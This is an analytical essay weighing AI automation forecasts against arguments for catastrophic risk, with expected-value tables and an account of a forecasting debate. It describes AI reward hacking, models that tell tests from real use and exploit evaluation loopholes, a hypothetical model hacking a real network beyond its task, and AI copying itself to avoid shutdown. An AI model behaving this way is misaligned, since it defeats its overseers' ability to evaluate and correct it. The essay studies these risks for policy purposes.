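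Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so an old bias may already be gone. Steinhardt's machine-learning researchers made better forecasts within a year. Others may overcorrect. By July 2026, measurable progress had run at only about three quarters of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario that someone might have relied on after deciding in early 2025 that every expert was too cautious.

There is even less evidence about job forecasts. Hinton's prediction is famous because it failed so visibly, while correct forecasts attract less attention. For example, a forecast in the late 1990s that online booking would eliminate most travel agents' jobs would have been right. A fair test would need a list of forecasts compiled before the outcomes were known. The organisers of the 2022 tournament compiled such a list, which includes a question about labour force participation in rich countries that comes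 due in 2030.

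## How to weigh automation forecasts against arguments about catastrophe

The organisers of the 2022 tournament also asked how likely AI was to make humanity extinct by 2100. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the AI experts' median answer as 3% and the superforecasters' as 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions that have since come due and their estimates of long-term risk, so those questions don't show which group to believe. A forecaster's good record of predicting benchmark results is therefore little help in judging their forecast of catastrophe.

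Catastrophic-risk arguments are about how advanced AI could cause harm on the scale of a civilisation, for example by escaping human control or by being deliberately used to make a biological weapon. The loss-of-control argument is the most similar to an automation forecast, because both start from AI that can do most of what people do.

### Four premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sets out a well-known version of the argument in six premises, which the table condenses to four.

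| Premise | State of the evidence | Does mass automation of knowledge work require it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes able to do most cognitive work | Researchers have measured progress on tests and extrapolate the rest | Yes |
| People give it wide autonomy | Surveys measure early use; wide autonomy is an extrapolation | Yes, for ordinary work |
| Its aims diverge from ours so far that it seeks power at our expense | Researchers have seen small divergences; the dangerous kind has no precedent | No |
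| Safeguards fail and people permanently lose control | No precedent | No |

METR's time horizons and the Remote Labor Index are evidence for the first premise, so they raise the probability of both mass automation and catastrophe. They provide little evidence about the last two premises.

Thousands of insurers, law firms and hospitals would have to hand over work to AI before most office jobs disappeared, whereas a catastrophe might require only one AI company to let its most capable systems run its research with little supervision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes "economic skeptics", some of whom expect very capable AI soon but think the economy will not be transformed until the 2040s or later. Someone with that view could be calm about office jobs and still worry about losing control of AI.

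Successful automation would be mild evidence against the third premise. An insurer won't leave claims to a system that keeps pursuing other goals, so widespread unsupervised use would suggest that obvious misbehaviour had become rare. It would not rule out systems that behave well only while people can correct them.

### Would AI's aims diverge from ours?

Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour that looks right, but a system can learn to pursue something slightly different. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

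Thorstad argues that nobody has shown that such failures would grow into the kind a catastrophe requires. Power would plausibly help an AI system achieve almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that most systems would seek it, let alone permanently disempower humanity to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

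Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues built a model in which, for most possible goals, an agent does better by keeping its options open, which it can't do if it is switched off. Thorstad thinks such theorems are also too weak to support the argument, because an agent could prefer to stay switched on but be unwilling to disempower everyone to do so.

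Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against stories in which AI follows an instruction so literally that it causes a disaster, but a model that answers a question correctly may still act badly during a long task.

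A model's actions during a task would be better evidence than its statements about the task. Suppose a developer asks a model to break into a simulated company network but has mistakenly given the model internet access. The model then breaks into a real company's network despite signs that the network is not simulated.

Such a case would make the third premise somewhat more likely, because a capable model would have done something serious that nobody wanted. But recklessness in a task that people had set is very different from an independent aim of gaining power, and Thorstad's objection would still apply to the step from one to the other. His objection leaves the premise unproved but doesn't show that it is false.

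### Would safeguards fail?

Carlsmith thinks an AI system that sought power might not get it. Smaller failures might come first, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and people might respond with product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He points out that the United States cut back on nuclear power after high-profile accidents, and that people have avoided cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons.

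He also describes how such corrections could fail. Safer methods may cost more or make a system less capable, so careful developers could fall behind careless ones. A system with long-term aims might behave well long after its release because open defiance would still be too risky. And if AI automates AI research, AI's abilities may grow too fast for people to learn from early failures. Forecasts of automated AI research are therefore the most directly relevant to whether safeguards will hold.

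Testing before release has become a less dependable safeguard. One of the preconditions in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) was that some AI systems would know whether they were in training or in use. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

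### A worked example

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. That figure can serve as an estimate for the first premise, but only a rough one, because the scenario includes capable robots and ends in 2030. The other values below are invented, and each assumes that the premises above it are true.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most cognitive work | 14% | 14% |
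| People give it wide autonomy | 50% | 90% |
| Its aims diverge dangerously | 2% | 50% |
| Safeguards fail | 5% | 50% |
| **All four** | **0.007%** | **3.15%** |
| All four, if the first premise were 50% likely | 0.025% | 11.25% |
| All four, if the first premise were certain | 0.05% | 22.5% |

The low and high results, about 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 32, differ by a factor of 450. The premise about aims contributes a factor of 25, the one about safeguards a factor of 10, and the one about autonomy a factor of 1.8. Even if news about automation made the first premise certain, it would raise either result only about sevenfold.

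A single average would hide this spread. If each uncertain premise is equally likely to have its low or its high value, independently of the others, the average of the eight possible results is 0.7%, but the median is only 0.15%, because two high results pull up the average. Bates makes this point about chains of very uncertain probabilities in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. His own best estimate of the risk was 1.6%. However, the average is the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the money is meant to prevent the rare bad cases.

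Multiplying the probabilities of premises can also make the estimate too low, for three reasons Carlsmith lists. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the result. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. In May 2022 Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. By existential catastrophe he meant an event, such as extinction, that drastically reduces the potential value of humanity's future. But he warned that such specific visions of the future are usually wrong, and that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

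To compare precautions, suppose, again for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, or eight to nine years of the world's present output. Suppose also that independent audits would cost $1 billion and remove 5% of the risk, while a pause of several years in advanced AI development would cost $5 trillion in lost benefits and remove half the risk.

expected benefit = probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss

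| | Audits | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 billion | $5 trillion |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 0.007% | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 0.7% | $350 billion | $3.5 trillion |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 3.15% | $1.6 trillion | $15.8 trillion |
| Risk at which benefit equals cost | 0.002% | 1% |

The audits are worthwhile across the whole range. The pause is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1%, so it is justified under the tournament's higher median, 3%, but not under the lower one, 0.38%. The case for a pause also depends on whether it would reduce the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase it. If they are right, a pause is a mistake at any probability, and it does more harm when the risk is higher.

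### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such probabilities at all. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. Even among the tournament's AI experts, a quarter put the risk of extinction at 0.25% or less and another quarter at 12% or more.

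Track records can't show whose judgement to trust about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who gives the same forecasts, except that they never give a probability below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

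They also argue that, to act legitimately, a government that restricts people's freedom must give them reasons they could accept. A ban on releasing openly available AI models would certainly burden researchers and small companies, while the probability of the harm it is meant to prevent is a guess.

The best case for dealing with well-evidenced harms first is that people can measure whether the money spent on them did any good. A hospital can count the sepsis cases that a prediction tool misses, change the tool and count again. Nobody can do this for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Others can check forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, so Narayanan and Kapoor are more willing to use these than forecasts of catastrophe. They think the checkable forecasts could help governments prepare for economic disruption.

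On the other side, a missing base rate doesn't make a risk small. In 1944 nobody had a base rate for nuclear weapons destroying cities. *Big bang, low bar* answers an editorial in *Nature* that called for less talk of an AI doomsday and more attention to present risks. The paper argues that the higher the stakes, the less evidence people should need before taking a risk seriously. If the harm would be permanent, people who wait for proof may be too late to prevent it.

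A government that refuses to put a number on the risk still has to judge it, because leaving AI unrestricted means acting as if the risk were low enough to accept. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities let people hold forecasters to account and complement tools such as scenario planning. The argument works better for forecasts of AI's progress than for forecasts of extinction, which still face the problem of the hundred million forecasts.

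A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI would increase it. They promised to argue for that claim in a later essay. Their stronger point is that whoever wants to limit other people's freedom bears the burden of proof, which is a reason to demand more evidence for a pause than for an audit.

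### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is rational even if God is very unlikely to exist, because the reward would be infinite. Some people count everyone who might ever have lived among the losses from extinction. If that made the loss in the example a million times as large, the pause would be worth its cost even at a risk of one in 100 million. No realistic evidence could bring an estimate of the risk below that, so the argument would justify almost any precaution.

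Defenders of early action can reply that their case doesn't depend on future generations. The example leaves those generations out, and the pause is still worthwhile at any risk above 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk to billions of living people would have drastic implications for policy, so they concentrate on arguing that the 1% estimate has no sound basis.

Defenders can also say that the estimates are not tiny, because homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. But this reply relies on numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor consider guesses.

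A third reply is that the same wager can be used to argue against a pause, because there is also some tiny chance that a pause would delay the cure for a terrible pandemic or leave the most reckless developer in the lead. Once someone counts every remote possibility of enormous harm, the calculation can support either side. This answers the charge that concern about AI must justify anything, but it also weakens any case for a pause that rests only on the size of the stakes. The case for a pause needs evidence that the risk is real and that a pause would reduce it.

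### Eight weeks of structured argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that automation forecasts are not the main source of disagreement about catastrophe, because people who agree about AI's abilities can still disagree about the risk. In spring 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. For eight weeks they read, debated and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

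| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worriers |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI has very bad effects at some point in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

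The two groups agreed almost exactly on whether the first premise would hold by 2100, but their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed by a factor of 250. Questions about near-term economic effects were not among those most likely to change their minds, so a wave of office automation before 2030 would probably leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worriers started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The worriers were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations. One of the best questions the groups found for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar organisation would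 report by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the institute expected the answer to one of its top questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

The study was small and predates most of the progress since ChatGPT, and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped choose the worried experts. Other evidence fits its main result. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments about AI from a popular podcast, including some about jobs, and found that the two sides differ mainly over causes and predictions, and less over values. Researchers also often hold on to their views in disputes. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about a third of scholars who had worked with an opponent clearly reported that beliefs had changed.

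Some of the gap may come from asking for a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) compares the problem to a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, the probability of rolling a star is one in three, but that figure doesn't show that you know nothing about the other three sides.

probability = evidence for ÷ (evidence for + evidence against)

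Lohn shows that two groups could agree completely on the evidence for catastrophe and still give the study's original medians:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Worriers | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

In this hypothetical case, the groups disagree only about how good the evidence for safety is. The real groups probably also disagreed about the evidence for danger, since the worriers took the extinct animals seriously. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would still be guesses, as Lohn acknowledges, but they would show whether an expert who says 25% has found strong evidence of danger or very little evidence of any kind.

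### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics often say that arguments about catastrophic risk draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different risks.

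Reading about existential threats strengthened people's belief that AI could cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people considered more likely than existential threats throughout. In the second experiment, the threatening headlines lowered ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such effect.

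These results are good evidence that a few headlines don't crowd out people's other worries. They don't cover competition for research money or legislators' time, where one concern could displace another even if the public worries about both.

People who want the public to care about AI may do better by talking about jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that messages about employment, relationships and mental health raise more concern. This gives campaigners a reason to present job losses as a step towards catastrophe, even though much of the evidence about jobs has no bearing on the last two premises.

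### Measures both camps support

The joint essay in Asterisk shows that people can agree on a lot without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. In it, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team, among others, agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave in line with human values and expectations. They recommend treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and never giving it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They say present systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. These limits address the second premise and would still let an accountant use AI on tax returns.

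Other proposals would make it easier to notice when safeguards are failing. Developers would disclose their safety measures, independent auditors would examine systems during and after training, and the law would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. Governments would employ people who can follow the technology, and would watch for a company that is using AI to improve its own AI rapidly and in secret. The authors also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its weaknesses by using it.

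Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls outside the AI system to help manage it even if alignment stays unsolved. *AI 2027* argues that those controls will fail once AI is far more capable than people, which would make solving alignment essential. Both views support the same measures for today's systems.

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because AI's abilities grow quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Narayanan, Acemoglu and Hinton were among their report's senior advisers, and Kapoor was one of its writers, though it doesn't necessarily represent their individual views.

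The same dilemma applies to jobs, since employment figures may not show which path the economy is on until after 2027. But a government that reacts late to job losses can still pay benefits, fund retraining or change taxes, even if many people suffer in the meantime, whereas it could not reverse a permanent loss of control over AI. That difference justifies some early spending to reduce catastrophic risk, even for someone who thinks job losses are much more likely.

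Developers can partly avoid the dilemma with "if-then" commitments, which specify in advance what safeguards they will add if tests find a particular dangerous ability. This lets a company postpone an expensive precaution until there is evidence that it is needed. The commitments depend on tests that can detect the danger, and detection is harder when models can distinguish tests from real use. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve, though most such measures remain voluntary.
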